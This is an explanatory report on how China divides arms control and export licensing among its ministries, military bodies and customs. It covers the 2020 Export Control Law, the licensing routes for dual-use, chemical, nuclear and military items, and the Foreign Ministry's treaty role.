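# Who runs arms control and export licensing in China

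## Controlled goods, treaty duties and the bodies of the Chinese state

Arms control covers the treaties, pledges and national policies that states use to limit weapons and the spread of the means to make them. Export licensing extends arms control to companies, which must get their government's permission before selling certain goods or technologies abroad. China divides this work among several agencies. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) handles arms control treaties, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and separate nuclear, defense-industry and military bodies deal with nuclear exports and arms. Customs officers check the licenses at the border.

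An export license is official permission to send a particular item abroad, usually to a named buyer and for a stated purpose. The end user is the person or company that will finally hold the item, and the end use is what they will do with it. Officials ask about both because they can seldom decide from the item alone, since the same corrosion-resistant valve can go into a fertilizer plant or a nerve gas plant.

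Such controls are meant mainly to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and other sensitive items, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). States, including China, also use them to promote economic interests and put pressure on rivals. Since 2023 China has required licenses for a growing list of critical materials, including rare earths and some materials that few other governments would treat as military goods. A study by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues for the Dutch government's China Knowledge Network describes a worldwide shift toward these uses over the past decade, during which China went from being mainly a target of American controls to an increasingly assertive user of its own. So the offices that carry out China's nonproliferation duties also carry out its trade retaliation, and a new Chinese control may have little to do with any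 treaty.

### The State Council and the Central Military Commission

China's constitution places the National People's Congress, the national legislature, at the top of the state. Its Standing Committee acts for it between the yearly sessions. Two bodies directly below the Congress matter for export control. The State Council is the central government, led by the premier, with the ministers as members. The Central Military Commission (CMC) commands the armed forces. The State Council and the chairperson of the CMC both answer to the Congress and its Standing Committee under Articles 92 and 94 (NPC Observer, *PRC Constitution (2018)*, English translation, 2023).

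The State Council and the Central Military Commission (CMC) do not answer to each other. Article 89 of the constitution lets the State Council lead "the ministries and commissions", set their tasks and annul their rules, but these commissions are civilian bodies, such as the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. The article gives the State Council no power over the CMC. The CMC directs the armed forces and has no authority over ministries. A commerce minister and the general who runs weapons procurement therefore cannot give each other instructions. Below the full National People's Congress, only its Standing Committee has the constitutional task of overseeing both the State Council and the CMC.

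The work of the State Council and the Central Military Commission (CMC) overlaps. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), the State Council leads defense research and production, while the CMC decides which weapons the armed forces will have and shares in leading that research and production. Selling a missile abroad therefore concerns both bodies, because the State Council is largely responsible for the factory and the CMC for the missile itself. Article 17 of the law requires them to set up a mechanism for settling major defense issues together.

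The State Council and the CMC have equal standing in law, but the CMC has more power over military policy. The version of the defense law in force since January 2021 weakened the State Council's role in making that policy and handed decisions to the CMC, as Chan reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The Communist Party stands above both bodies. There are two CMCs, one selected by the Party's Central Committee and one by the Congress, as Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* explains. The same people normally sit on both, and Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, chairs them. China also has a Ministry of National Defense under the State Council, but it exists mainly for diplomacy and public relations, according to the *South China Morning Post*'s *What is China's Central Military Commission and why is it so powerful?*. The military's say over exports comes through the CMC's own departments.

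### The ministries, and their older names

Civilian agencies differ in rank and position more than their titles suggest. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) shows the 26 departments that make up the State Council proper, including the MFA, MOFCOM, the NDRC, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT, also called the industry ministry here). The General Administration of Customs (GACC) is directly under the State Council and is not part of any ministry.

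The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), which oversees the defense industry, is a national administration under the industry ministry (MIIT). The China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA), which reviews nuclear exports, is listed on the chart as a name that MIIT uses externally. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and public AI services, is both a State Council office and a Party office, with one staff under two names.

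Older documents use names that have since disappeared, and three of them come up constantly in writing on Chinese export control.

| Earlier body | Present body | Year of change | Place in the state today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Trade and Economic Cooperation | Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | 2003 | Department of the State Council |
| Commission of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (COSTIND) | SASTIND | 2008 | Under MIIT |
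| General Armaments Department | Equipment Development Department (EDD) | 2016 | Department of the CMC |

*China's evolving nuclear export control regime* (Xu 2019), a University of Maryland working paper, gives the first date. The second change came with the government restructuring of 2008, when, as Xu also notes, the CAEA came under MIIT. The third came with Xi's reorganization of the military high command in January 2016. Each changed more than a name. COSTIND had been a commission of ministerial rank, while its successor reports to a minister. The General Armaments Department had been one of the army's four general headquarters, while the EDD is part of the CMC itself.

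### From an international duty to a ministry's task

Treaty duties usually reach a Chinese exporter through a regulation or a ministry's notice, and the constitution lays out the steps in between. The State Council concludes treaties with foreign states. The Standing Committee decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president then ratifies those it approves. The State Council can then issue administrative regulations, which rank just below statutes, and assign the work to particular ministries, which write detailed rules within their own fields. For duties that fall on the armed forces, the defense law gives the CMC matching powers to issue military regulations and set the tasks of its own departments.

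UN sanctions on North Korea show the last step most clearly. Security Council resolutions bind China as a UN member, but they do not specify which machine parts a customs officer in Dandong should stop. Xu recounts that in 2013 MOFCOM and other authorities published a 236-page list of dual-use items and technologies banned from export to North Korea, citing three resolutions by number. Four more lists followed between June 2016 and April 2018 as the Security Council passed further resolutions.

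A political pledge can also become Chinese law without a treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China joined in 2004, is a group of exporting states that agree on guidelines for nuclear trade. SIPRI stresses that these guidelines are not legally binding. China's 1997 nuclear export regulation had already barred help to any foreign facility outside the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The 2006 revision made the group's stricter guideline binding on Chinese exporters by requiring the importing country to have comprehensive safeguards, which cover all its nuclear material and not only the facility that China supplies.

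China also has three principles for its military exports. The exports should serve the recipient's legitimate self-defense, should not harm regional or world peace, and should not interfere in the recipient's internal affairs. The November 2025 white paper on arms control, available on the Foreign Ministry's website, sets these principles beside the Arms Trade Treaty, which China joined in July 2020. The treaty creates duties toward other states, while the principles are a policy that Beijing set for itself. They leave Chinese officials a good deal of room, because a seller could describe almost any arms sale as helping legitimate self-defense.

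### The Export Control Law of 2020

Until the late 1970s, state trading companies held a monopoly on foreign trade, and the government controlled exports by administrative means. According to Xu, this no longer worked by the early 1990s, when more than 2,500 companies had the right to trade abroad. The government turned to published rules. The State Council Information Office's *China's Export Controls* (2021) lists six such regulations, covering chemicals, nuclear goods, arms, missiles and biological agents. China added a single overarching statute in 2020, and the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) replaced the separate dual-use rules for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile-related goods.

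That statute is the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). MOFCOM was its principal drafter, according to the legislative record in NPC Observer's *Export Control Law of the People’s Republic of China*, and the State Council submitted it to the Standing Committee, which adopted it on October 17, 2020, after three rounds of deliberation. It took effect on December 1. Article 2 sets out four categories of controlled items:

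- Dual-use items are goods, technologies and services that can serve civilian purposes and also military ones, or that can add to military potential, especially in making or using weapons of mass destruction and the means to deliver them.
- Military products are equipment, special production equipment and related goods, technologies and services for military purposes.
- Nuclear items are nuclear materials and equipment, the non-nuclear materials that reactors use, and related technologies and services.
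- The last category takes in other goods, technologies and services that relate to national security and interests or to nonproliferation and other international obligations.

The first three categories have at least a rough technical boundary, but the fourth has none because it depends on a judgment about China's interests or on a duty China has accepted. It can therefore cover items that nobody had in mind in 2020. Technical documents and data about an item count as part of that item. The law also defines export broadly. It covers sending an item out of the country and a Chinese person or organization providing one to a foreigner, so an engineer who hands controlled drawings to a foreign colleague may be exporting even if nothing passes through customs.

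An exporter needs a license for anything on the published control list or under a temporary control. Article 12 also has what specialists call a catch-all, which requires the exporter to apply even for an unlisted item if it knows, should know or has heard from the authorities that the export could endanger national security, help make or use weapons of mass destruction, or serve terrorism. Officials weighing an application must consider national security, the destination, the end user, the end use and China's "international obligations and commitments". That wording seems broad enough to include political pledges as well as treaties.

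The law does not say who these officials are. The first paragraph of Article 5 assigns export control to the departments of the State Council and the CMC that have export control functions, each within its own duties, and calls them collectively the "state export control authorities". It names no ministry. Other State Council and CMC departments do related work, and a national coordination mechanism handles major matters. Later articles refer to the authorities "on dual-use items" and "on military products", again without naming them. No agency is called the "state export control authorities", though an English reader can easily take the phrase for an agency's title.

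Since the State Council and the CMC each set the tasks of their own departments, either could give export control work to another department without asking the legislature to amend Article 5. But major policies, temporary controls on unlisted items (for up to two years at a time) and bans need the approval of the State Council, or of the State Council and the CMC together. Under Article 24, the proposal and the contract for a major arms export must always go to both bodies.

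### The older regime for technology trade

A second statute, the Foreign Trade Law of 1994, also lets the government stop technology from leaving China. *China adopts revised Foreign Trade Law* (Xinhua, 2025) reports that the Standing Committee adopted the latest revision on December 27, 2025, with effect from March 1, 2026. Article 16, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Releases Foreign Trade Law With IP Chapter*, lets companies trade goods and technologies freely unless a law or regulation provides otherwise. Contracts for freely tradable technology need only be registered. Restricted technology needs a license, and prohibited technology may not leave the country.

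The grounds for restriction in Article 18 go far beyond security and include public morality, health, the environment, domestic shortages, the development of particular domestic industries and treaty duties. The 2025 revision added an open-ended ground for any other necessary case, which Geopolitechs' *Strengthening Legal Toolkit for International Economic Confrontation*, a commentary on the new text, interprets as giving officials considerably more discretion. The commentary also traces the authority for the technology catalogue to this law. The catalogue is MOFCOM's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission, and it is separate from the control list under the Export Control Law.

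Responsibility is also simpler here because the Foreign Trade Law puts one department in charge, the State Council's "competent department of foreign trade". This is MOFCOM, which works with other State Council departments on the catalogues. The articles on those catalogues give the CMC no role, even in temporary bans.

Which law applies affects how a company can challenge a license refusal and what fine it faces for exporting without a license. Under the Export Control Law, a company that is refused a license can ask for an administrative review, and the result is final. Under the Foreign Trade Law, it can also sue in court. The Export Control Law's fine for exporting a controlled item without a license is five to ten times the illegal turnover, once that turnover reaches 500,000 yuan. The Foreign Trade Law's fine for unlicensed technology exports applies only where no other law or regulation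 sets a penalty. It is one to five times the illegal gains above the same threshold, and gains are usually considerably smaller than turnover.

A technology can plausibly fall under both laws, since both cover technology and allow restrictions for national security. Under Article 80 of the Foreign Trade Law, any special provisions in other laws or regulations prevail for dual-use items, military products, nuclear materials and other items tied to security and international obligations. An exporter of advanced technology therefore has to check both the dual-use control list and the technology catalogue, because a technology missing from one may still appear on the other.

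## Which body licenses which goods

The Export Control Law does not name a licensing ministry, so the regulations for each type of item determine which agency a company applies to. MOFCOM decides on most dual-use goods. The CAEA takes applications for nuclear materials and reactor equipment, and MIIT reviews exports of the chemicals most closely related to chemical weapons. SASTIND and the military's Equipment Development Department (EDD) divide arms exports between them.

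### Authorities and advisers

A competent authority is the body the law designates to decide a given kind of application. Chinese regulations usually identify it by function and leave out its title. The State Council's 2024 regulation on dual-use items, for example, refers throughout to the State Council department responsible for commerce, which is MOFCOM. Article 4 puts MOFCOM in charge of dual-use export control and leaves "other relevant national departments" to do related work within their own duties. Article 17 lets MOFCOM review an application alone or with those departments, but MOFCOM grants or refuses the license in either case.

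A body that MOFCOM only consults may still have a lot of influence. A commerce official with no background in rocketry would probably hesitate to license missile components if the EDD objected. But the exporter cannot apply to the EDD for that license, and MOFCOM issues any refusal, whatever the EDD advised. Under Article 45, MOFCOM also punishes violations of the dual-use rules, except where another law or regulation gives that task to customs.

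No single agency is the competent authority for the whole process of licensing nuclear exports. The China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA) receives and reviews the application, a second body reviews it again, and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issues the license. Either reviewer can stop the export.

### Dual-use items

MOFCOM does its licensing through one bureau, which also pursues companies that export without a license. According to Xu, the ministry created the bureau in 2014 by merging two divisions, and gave it units for licensing, security review, and investigation and enforcement, among others.

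Commerce officials need outside expertise to judge a centrifuge part or a virus culture. The 2021 white paper by the State Council Information Office lists the bodies that regulate each kind of dual-use item jointly with MOFCOM:

- The CAEA joins it on nuclear dual-use items, which are industrial goods that can also help to make nuclear weapons.
- SASTIND and the EDD join it on missile-related items, with other bodies as required.
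- The Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs and the National Health Commission join it on biological items, again with others as required.
- The State Cryptography Administration joins it on commercial encryption products.

MOFCOM regulates one group, dual-use items related to certain chemicals, without a named partner.

Xu gives the example of variable frequency drives, which control the speed of electric motors in ordinary factories and can also run the centrifuges that enrich uranium. MOFCOM has refused licenses for these drives because of the importing country, the technical specifications, the quantity ordered and missing information about the purchaser. The CAEA can help with the specifications, but MOFCOM has more reason to know about the other three points, which concern the buyer and the deal.

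Most of these partnerships lost their separate legal basis on December 1, 2024, when the new dual-use regulation replaced the older rules. The new text refers only to "relevant national departments" and does not name the CAEA, the EDD or the health authorities. The partnerships have probably continued, because those agencies still have the expertise. But MOFCOM now has more freedom to choose which agencies it consults, and exporters can no longer learn from the regulation which ones will see their applications.

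Under Article 17 of the 2024 regulation, MOFCOM and the other departments must report an export with a significant impact on national security and interests to the State Council, or to the State Council and the CMC, for approval. The regulation has no test for when the CMC must also approve. The old missile rules were stricter about temporary controls on unlisted items. Article 17 of those rules, in China Daily's *Regulations on Export Control of Missiles and Missile-related Items and Technologies* (2015), required both the State Council and the CMC to approve such controls, whereas the 2024 regulation allows the State Council to approve them without the CMC.

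Article 47 of the 2024 regulation also places the open-ended fourth category of items in the Export Control Law under the dual-use rules, and so under MOFCOM. If China controls a new kind of product in this category, applications will go to MOFCOM unless another law or regulation assigns them to another body.

### Chemicals

Two ministries license chemical exports, and which one is responsible depends on the list the chemical is on. Controlled chemicals are those listed under a separate regulation on monitored chemicals. The most dangerous class is substances that can be used directly as chemical weapons. The 2021 edition of the government's *Catalogue of Dual-Use Items and Technologies Subject to Import and Export Licensing* includes sulfur mustard and three nitrogen mustards in that class.

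MIIT is the competent authority for controlled chemicals. According to the State Council Information Office, it reviews each export itself and works with MOFCOM only on accrediting the companies that may trade in them. Article 47 of the 2024 regulation kept this arrangement, leaving controlled chemicals under their own regulation and having MIIT apply the Export Control Law and the dual-use rules to anything that regulation doesn't cover.

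MOFCOM licenses other chemicals with military uses and the equipment for making them. A company that sells one customer a controlled chemical and the corrosion-resistant valves for handling it may therefore have to deal with both ministries.

The 2021 catalogue required the same type of document, a dual-use import or export license, for controlled chemicals, nuclear items and ordinary dual-use goods, so a customs officer could not necessarily tell from the license that MIIT had done the review.

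### Nuclear materials and equipment

Nuclear items in the strict sense, unlike nuclear dual-use items, still have their own regulation, which the State Council (2006) revised and the 2024 dual-use regulation did not annul. Only entities that the State Council has designated may export nuclear items at all, and each export goes through these steps:

1. The exporter applies to the CAEA with the contract, an end-user certificate, a laboratory analysis of any material, and the recipient's written assurances.
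2. The CAEA gives its opinion within 15 working days. If it objects, the application goes no further.
3. If the CAEA agrees and the export consists of nuclear material, it sends the file to SASTIND (COSTIND in the 2006 text) for a second review. If the export consists of equipment, reactor materials or technology, the file goes to MOFCOM instead. Either body can bring in other departments, and each has 15 working days.
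4. If the export could significantly affect national security, the public interest or foreign policy, the reviewers consult the MFA and other departments. Where necessary the case goes up to the State Council, and the time limits then no longer apply.
5. MOFCOM issues the license and informs the CAEA in writing. The exporter presents the license to customs.

Each reviewer can extend its deadline by 15 working days. The limit for a case that does not go to the State Council is therefore 30 to 60 working days.

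A nuclear agency receives the application first because of the assurances the recipient must give. The foreign government must promise not to use the supplies for any nuclear explosion and must physically protect the material. It must also agree not to use Chinese enrichment technology to enrich uranium above 20 percent without Beijing's consent. The recipient may not pass the items to a third party without the CAEA's prior written consent, so the CAEA keeps some authority long after the shipment leaves China. But if a recipient breaks its promises, the defense-industry agency and MOFCOM, acting with the MFA and other departments, can suspend further exports.

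The second review may be less independent for uranium than for a reactor pump, because the CAEA and SASTIND are both under MIIT, while MOFCOM is a separate ministry. Still, the seller and the regulator are more separate than they used to be. According to Xu, the China Nuclear Industry Corporation, the main state-owned nuclear company, used to approve its own subsidiaries' exports with "ratification documents" instead of licenses. The company lost its remaining export control functions after the reorganizations of 1998 and 1999.

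The CMC has no role in these steps. Under the regulation, even the hardest cases go only to the State Council, although nuclear material has the most obvious military use of any item here. One possible reason is that the rules cover civilian supply to foreign facilities under international inspection, which the government regards as energy trade and diplomacy.

China's first general statute on nuclear energy, the *Atomic Energy Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2025), did not reassign export licensing. It took effect on January 15, 2026. Article 48 requires licenses for exports of nuclear items and nuclear dual-use items but does not name the body that grants them, and the law does not mention the CAEA. Article 49 adds strict limits on the most sensitive exports, such as equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel.

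The legislators deliberately left licensing unchanged. According to the *Explanation of the Draft Atomic Energy Law* (2025) in the Standing Committee gazette, some members pointed out in September 2025 that the Export Control Law and the dual-use regulation already had detailed rules on nuclear exports. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee then reworded Article 48 to say that the state controls these exports "according to law", which refers back to the existing rules. When members asked for a penalty for illegal nuclear exports, the committee likewise added a clause that refers to the export control legislation.

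The Atomic Energy Law is more specific about imports. Foreign suppliers of nuclear goods usually want the Chinese government to promise how China will use the goods. Under Article 50, the State Council department responsible for the nuclear industry handles these promises. On important questions about international inspections, that department must work out a proposal with the foreign affairs and commerce departments, and the State Council makes the decision if necessary. The department is probably the CAEA. MIIT and the CAEA wrote the first draft of the law, and Zhang Kejian, who presented the draft to the Standing Committee in April 2024, was both a vice minister of MIIT and the head of the CAEA. For imports of dual-use goods, MOFCOM issues the equivalent documents to foreign governments under Article 37 of the 2024 regulation.

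Military nuclear work is outside all of this. Article 59 has the State Council and the CMC write separate rules for it.

### Military products

Arms exports need more approvals than any other kind of export. The Export Control Law of the National People's Congress makes them a state monopoly, and Articles 23 to 25 set out four stages of approval. The deadlines are in the State Council's *Regulations on Administration of Arms Export* (2015), an English version of rules that the State Council and the Central Military Commission (CMC) issued together in 1997 and revised in 2002.

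A company first needs accreditation from the authorities to trade in arms, and must keep to the scope of that accreditation. For each sale, it then submits a project proposal. It may sign a contract with the foreign buyer only after the authorities approve the proposal.

The contract needs its own approval, and the company has to attach official documents from the recipient country. The authorities have 20 days to decide, and the contract has no effect until they approve it. The company then uses that approval to apply for an export license, which the authorities must issue within 10 days if the application meets the requirements. Customs clears the shipment based on the license. The company must also use an approved transport firm and get permission to show its products at an international arms fair.

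Because the political decision comes early in this process, officials can stop a sale before the company has promised anything to a foreign army, which avoids the embarrassment of breaking a signed contract. Little is left to decide by the time the company applies for the license.

Under Article 24, the State Council and the CMC must both approve major arms sales, after the authorities and other relevant departments have reviewed them. The dual-use rules, by contrast, sometimes allow the State Council to decide without the CMC. Neither the law nor the arms regulation defines "major", so the officials who receive a proposal have some control over whether it reaches the leadership. The arms export authority can decide on other proposals alone or jointly with other departments of the State Council and the CMC.

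SASTIND and the EDD share the work below that level. According to the State Council Information Office's white paper, they accredit companies, review projects and contracts, issue licenses and punish violations "in accordance with the division of their duties". The white paper does not explain that division, and neither does the Export Control Law or the older regulation, which refers to a single "competent arms export department". An outsider can therefore tell that a sale needs approval from SASTIND, the EDD or both, but not which.

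Article 47 of the 2024 dual-use regulation moved the items in Part I of the old missile control list to the arms list. Exporters of those items now need arms accreditation and the full sequence of approvals, while MOFCOM still controls the dual-use items in the rest of the old list. Military aid, military exchanges with other countries and overseas operations by China's own forces follow other rules under Article 47 of the Export Control Law, so a gift of weapons to a friendly government may never go through commercial licensing.

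### Which older accounts still hold

Much English-language writing on this subject relies on descriptions that are partly out of date because the law has changed. The most detailed is *Chasing the Dragon* (Medeiros 2005), a study for the American research organization RAND. It lists MOFCOM, the MFA, customs, the CAEA and COSTIND among the main participants, along with the police, an office that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention and, in some cases, the General Armaments Department.

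Medeiros described separate licensing routes for nuclear materials and nuclear equipment, and the 2006 regulation still separates them. He also described two tiers of chemical exports, one under the convention office and one under MOFCOM. The two tiers remain, but the white paper assigns the first to MIIT. The military's role seems more regular now. Medeiros wrote that the General Armaments Department took part only in some cases, whereas the white paper lists its successor, the EDD, as a standing regulator of arms and missile-related goods.

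Xu's 2019 account is still accurate in placing the CAEA under MIIT and describing it as a co-reviewer of nuclear dual-use items, although the regulation that gave it the reviewing role has lapsed. Xu also reported that a research institute under MOFCOM had criticized the rules for not always assigning tasks to specific agencies and for leaving some duties to be inferred. The 2024 regulation fixed this for MOFCOM by setting out its powers article by article, but made the problem worse for MOFCOM's partner agencies, which it no longer names.

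The white paper is still the best official guide to who works with whom, but its legal references are out of date. The 2024 regulation annulled three of the six regulations that the State Council Information Office listed and kept those on controlled chemicals, nuclear exports and arms exports. Further change may be under way. In August 2026 the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center's *Weekly Report on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026) announced a new State Council rule and described it as a key change extending the reach of export controls.

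### Drones, legged robots and joint signatures

Some products are close to the line between dual-use and military goods, which different authorities license. A drone that sprays rice fields can also drop explosives, and a large enough drone is itself a weapon. The maker applies to MOFCOM if the drone counts as a dual-use item, but needs accreditation as an arms trader and approval from SASTIND or the EDD if it counts as a military product.

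MOFCOM has a strong position in doubtful cases because it answers many classification questions. A company that cannot tell whether its product is a dual-use item can ask MOFCOM under Article 14 of the 2024 regulation. When customs officers suspect that an undeclared shipment needs a dual-use license, they can ask MOFCOM to identify the goods, and MOFCOM may consult outside experts. Even for nuclear items, customs can tell an exporter to obtain a document from MOFCOM showing whether the nuclear rules apply. These provisions do not let MOFCOM decide what belongs on the arms list, but its answers determine where many doubtful cases go first.

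China's drone rules of October 19, 2026, issued by MOFCOM, customs and the EDD, show how the agencies combine on a borderline product. MOFCOM's Announcement No. 49 (2026) also records that the State Council and the CMC had approved the decision. It covers drones that can fly under control beyond the operator's natural line of sight and stay in the air for at least three hours. It also covers drones with an endurance between 30 minutes and three hours if they can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 kilometers per hour or more. Other entries cover drones with a range of 300 kilometers or more, certain engines, and radio equipment that lets one station control more than ten aircraft.

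The announcement loosened some controls and tightened others. Guo Xiaobing, who heads a center for arms control research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, compared the old and new rules in Yicai's *Optimizing Drone Export Controls Is Timely and Necessary* (2026). The tank size above which spraying drones need a license rose from 20 liters to 80. Drones with an endurance of 30 minutes to three hours remain controlled, but exporters can register each shipment instead of applying for a license. The controls now also cover certain motors, speed controllers and carbon-fiber propeller blades, as well as technology for flight control, autonomous navigation and obstacle avoidance. Guo attributed the changes to rapid progress in commercial drones, looser American rules and the growing use of drones in war.

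Six weeks later China announced export controls on legged robots, which take effect on December 29. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) reports that only MOFCOM and customs signed this time. A MOFCOM spokesperson justified the controls by the robots' military uses, including reconnaissance and explosives disposal, so the EDD's absence seems surprising at first.

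Exporters of the drones apply to MOFCOM for a license, according to Yicai's *Three Departments: No Export of Specified Drone-Related Items Without a License* (2026), just as they would if MOFCOM had signed the rule alone. The EDD helped to issue the rule, but that does not make it the licensing authority. The signatures therefore do not show that the military has authority over drones but not over robots.

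The agencies that sign an announcement can also vary for the same product. On August 5, 2026, MOFCOM alone issued Announcement No. 34, which tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center. The measure required a strict review of each case and ruled out simplified licensing, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). A likely reason for the difference is that the August measure governed how MOFCOM's own officials treat one destination, whereas the October announcement rewrote the technical entries on the control list.

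An agency can have a say in licensing without signing the rules. Only MOFCOM and customs signed MOFCOM's *2026 Catalogue of Dual-Use Items and Technologies Subject to Import and Export Licensing* (2025), but the same announcement requires importers of radioactive isotopes to get approval from the Ministry of Ecology and Environment before MOFCOM's licensing office will give them a license.

The drone announcement records the CMC's approval separately from the EDD's signature, so the signature does not stand for that approval. Xinhua's report on the robots does not mention who approved the control on them. If the control is temporary, the State Council must have approved it, and the CMC may have too. If MOFCOM added the robots to the permanent list, the regulation requires it to work with "relevant national departments", which could include the EDD.

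The signatures on a rule offer a modest clue about which agencies had the greatest stake in it. Long-range drones overlap with missile technology, where the EDD already reviews exports with MOFCOM, while legged robots have no such history of joint review. That would explain why the signatures differ even if the same agencies license both products.

### The division by item

The table shows which body licenses which goods, based on the current regulations and the 2021 white paper. The co-reviewers listed for dual-use items come from the white paper because the 2024 regulation does not name them.

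| Item | Lead body | Co-reviewers | Final approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| General dual-use items, including the drones and legged robots of 2026 | MOFCOM | Other departments, depending on the item | MOFCOM; for exports with a significant impact on national security, the State Council, or the State Council and the CMC |
| Nuclear dual-use items | MOFCOM | CAEA | As for general dual-use items |
| Missile-related dual-use items | MOFCOM | SASTIND, EDD and others as required | As for general dual-use items |
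| Biological dual-use items | MOFCOM | Agriculture ministry, National Health Commission and others as required | As for general dual-use items |
| Commercial encryption products | MOFCOM | State Cryptography Administration | As for general dual-use items |
| Controlled chemicals | MIIT | MOFCOM, for accrediting exporters | MIIT |
| Nuclear materials | CAEA | SASTIND, alone or with others | SASTIND after the CAEA agrees, or the State Council where necessary; MOFCOM issues the license |
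| Nuclear equipment, reactor materials and related technology | CAEA | MOFCOM, alone or with SASTIND and others | MOFCOM after the CAEA agrees, or the State Council where necessary |
| Ordinary military products | SASTIND and EDD, by their division of duties | Other State Council and CMC departments in some cases | SASTIND or EDD |
| Major military products | SASTIND and EDD, by their division of duties | Relevant State Council and CMC departments | The State Council and the CMC together |

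## The Foreign Ministry's arms control department

The Department of Arms Control at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) negotiates many of the international obligations that China's licensing bodies carry out, but the ministry issues no export licenses itself. According to the MFA, the department reports on arms control, disarmament, nonproliferation, export control and security questions. It organizes treaty negotiations and policy development in these fields and guides the related work of Chinese embassies. It also works with other departments on individual cases and treaty compliance.

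The ministry's description does not mention approving exports. It also does not define "related cases", which could cover a license application or a foreign government's complaint about a Chinese company.

The department's public work is mostly diplomacy. Sun Xiaobo, its director general, spoke for China in April and May 2025 at a preparatory meeting for the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 2026 the ministry held a four-day seminar in Beijing on arms control diplomacy and organized visits to decommissioned nuclear facilities, according to Xinhua's *Chinese foreign ministry hosts seminar on advancing arms control diplomacy* (2026).

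### Treaty work and reports to the United Nations

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' (MFA) role in a treaty seems to depend on what the treaty requires inside China. The MFA is the national contact point for the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the November 2025 arms control white paper on its website. It works on the convention with the defense, science, police and agriculture ministries, the health commission and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The convention has no inspectors, and China's regular duties under it are mostly yearly declarations to the UN.

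The Chemical Weapons Convention is different because international inspectors visit factories. In 1997 the government put a vice premier in charge of carrying it out, with a dedicated office in Beijing and others in the provinces. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, which diplomats could hardly have managed on their own.

The Foreign Ministry also led the group that drafted China's report to the UN on its export controls, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2006). Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction and related materials away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and asks them to report on their measures. China filed its report in October 2004 and added to it in September 2005 and December 2007, according to UN records.

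That first report, the Government of China's *Report of China on implementation of United Nations Security Council resolution 1540* (2004), presents licensing as a single orderly procedure. Exporters apply to "the competent departments of the Central Government", which examine each case. Foreign buyers certify the end use and promise not to pass the goods on without permission, and a catch-all rule covers risky goods that are not on a list. The passage on licensing does not identify the departments or what each one decides.

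The report also describes China's nuclear control lists as exactly the same in scope as those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee, another group of nuclear exporters. It calls China's missile list "basically the same" as that of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which China had not joined. These comparisons helped the MFA argue that China met international standards.

The ministry has continued this work since the reports. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2024) records that the Security Council's 1540 Committee first visited China in 2014, and lists four training courses between 2015 and 2024 for the officials who handle the resolution in other Asia-Pacific governments. In *Remarks by Director General FU Cong at the Opening Session*, Fu (2019) welcomed participants to the third course on behalf of the ministry, which hosted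 it with the committee and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

### The white paper of November 2025

The 2025 white paper was China's first on arms control in 20 years. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, warned that it might disappoint readers who wanted more openness about China's nuclear arsenal. The white paper also gives little detail about export licensing. Its passage on export controls cites the 2020 law and the 2024 dual-use regulation, and describes teams of experts, stronger enforcement and information exchange between departments, but does not name a licensing ministry.

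The 2005 white paper was more specific. It named the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) as the body that examined exports of dual-use biological equipment and the state planning agency as the body that examined exports of controlled chemicals, and it explained when they had to involve the MFA (China Daily, 2005). The newer paper may be less detailed because the government published a separate white paper on export controls in 2021.

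In 2004 the government mainly wanted to show that Chinese controls were as strict as other countries'. The 2025 paper still describes China as a responsible exporter, but gives much more space to complaints about foreign controls. It opposes export controls "as a tool for decoupling" and defends developing countries' access to technology for peaceful purposes. It also promotes a resolution on peaceful uses that China first put to the UN General Assembly in 2021. Because China now restricts exports of rare earths and other materials itself, its diplomats have to criticize foreign restrictions while defending their own government's, and each new Chinese control probably makes that harder.

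The Ministry of Foreign Affairs has not always updated its public information to reflect changes in the law. Its list, *China's Non-proliferation and Export Control Laws and Regulations*, updated in August 2025, still included the 2002 regulation on biological exports, which the State Council had annulled almost nine months earlier. The white paper's list, published three months later, left the regulation out.

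### What the ministry can do about an export

Speaking for China abroad, proposing domestic rules, commenting on a license application and deciding it are four separate powers. The MFA does not control exports just because it speaks for China abroad. The table shows what the MFA can do under current law.

| Power | Dual-use items | Nuclear items | Military products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking for China abroad | Shared with MOFCOM | Yes, in treaty negotiations | Yes, in treaty negotiations |
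| Proposing domestic rules | Helps to rate the risk of destination countries | Helps to revise the control list | No role set out in the Export Control Law |
| Commenting on an application | If MOFCOM consults it | Reviewers must consult it on exports with an important effect on security, the public interest or foreign policy | Possible, but the Export Control Law does not require it |
| Deciding an application | No | No, but it takes part in suspending exports | No |

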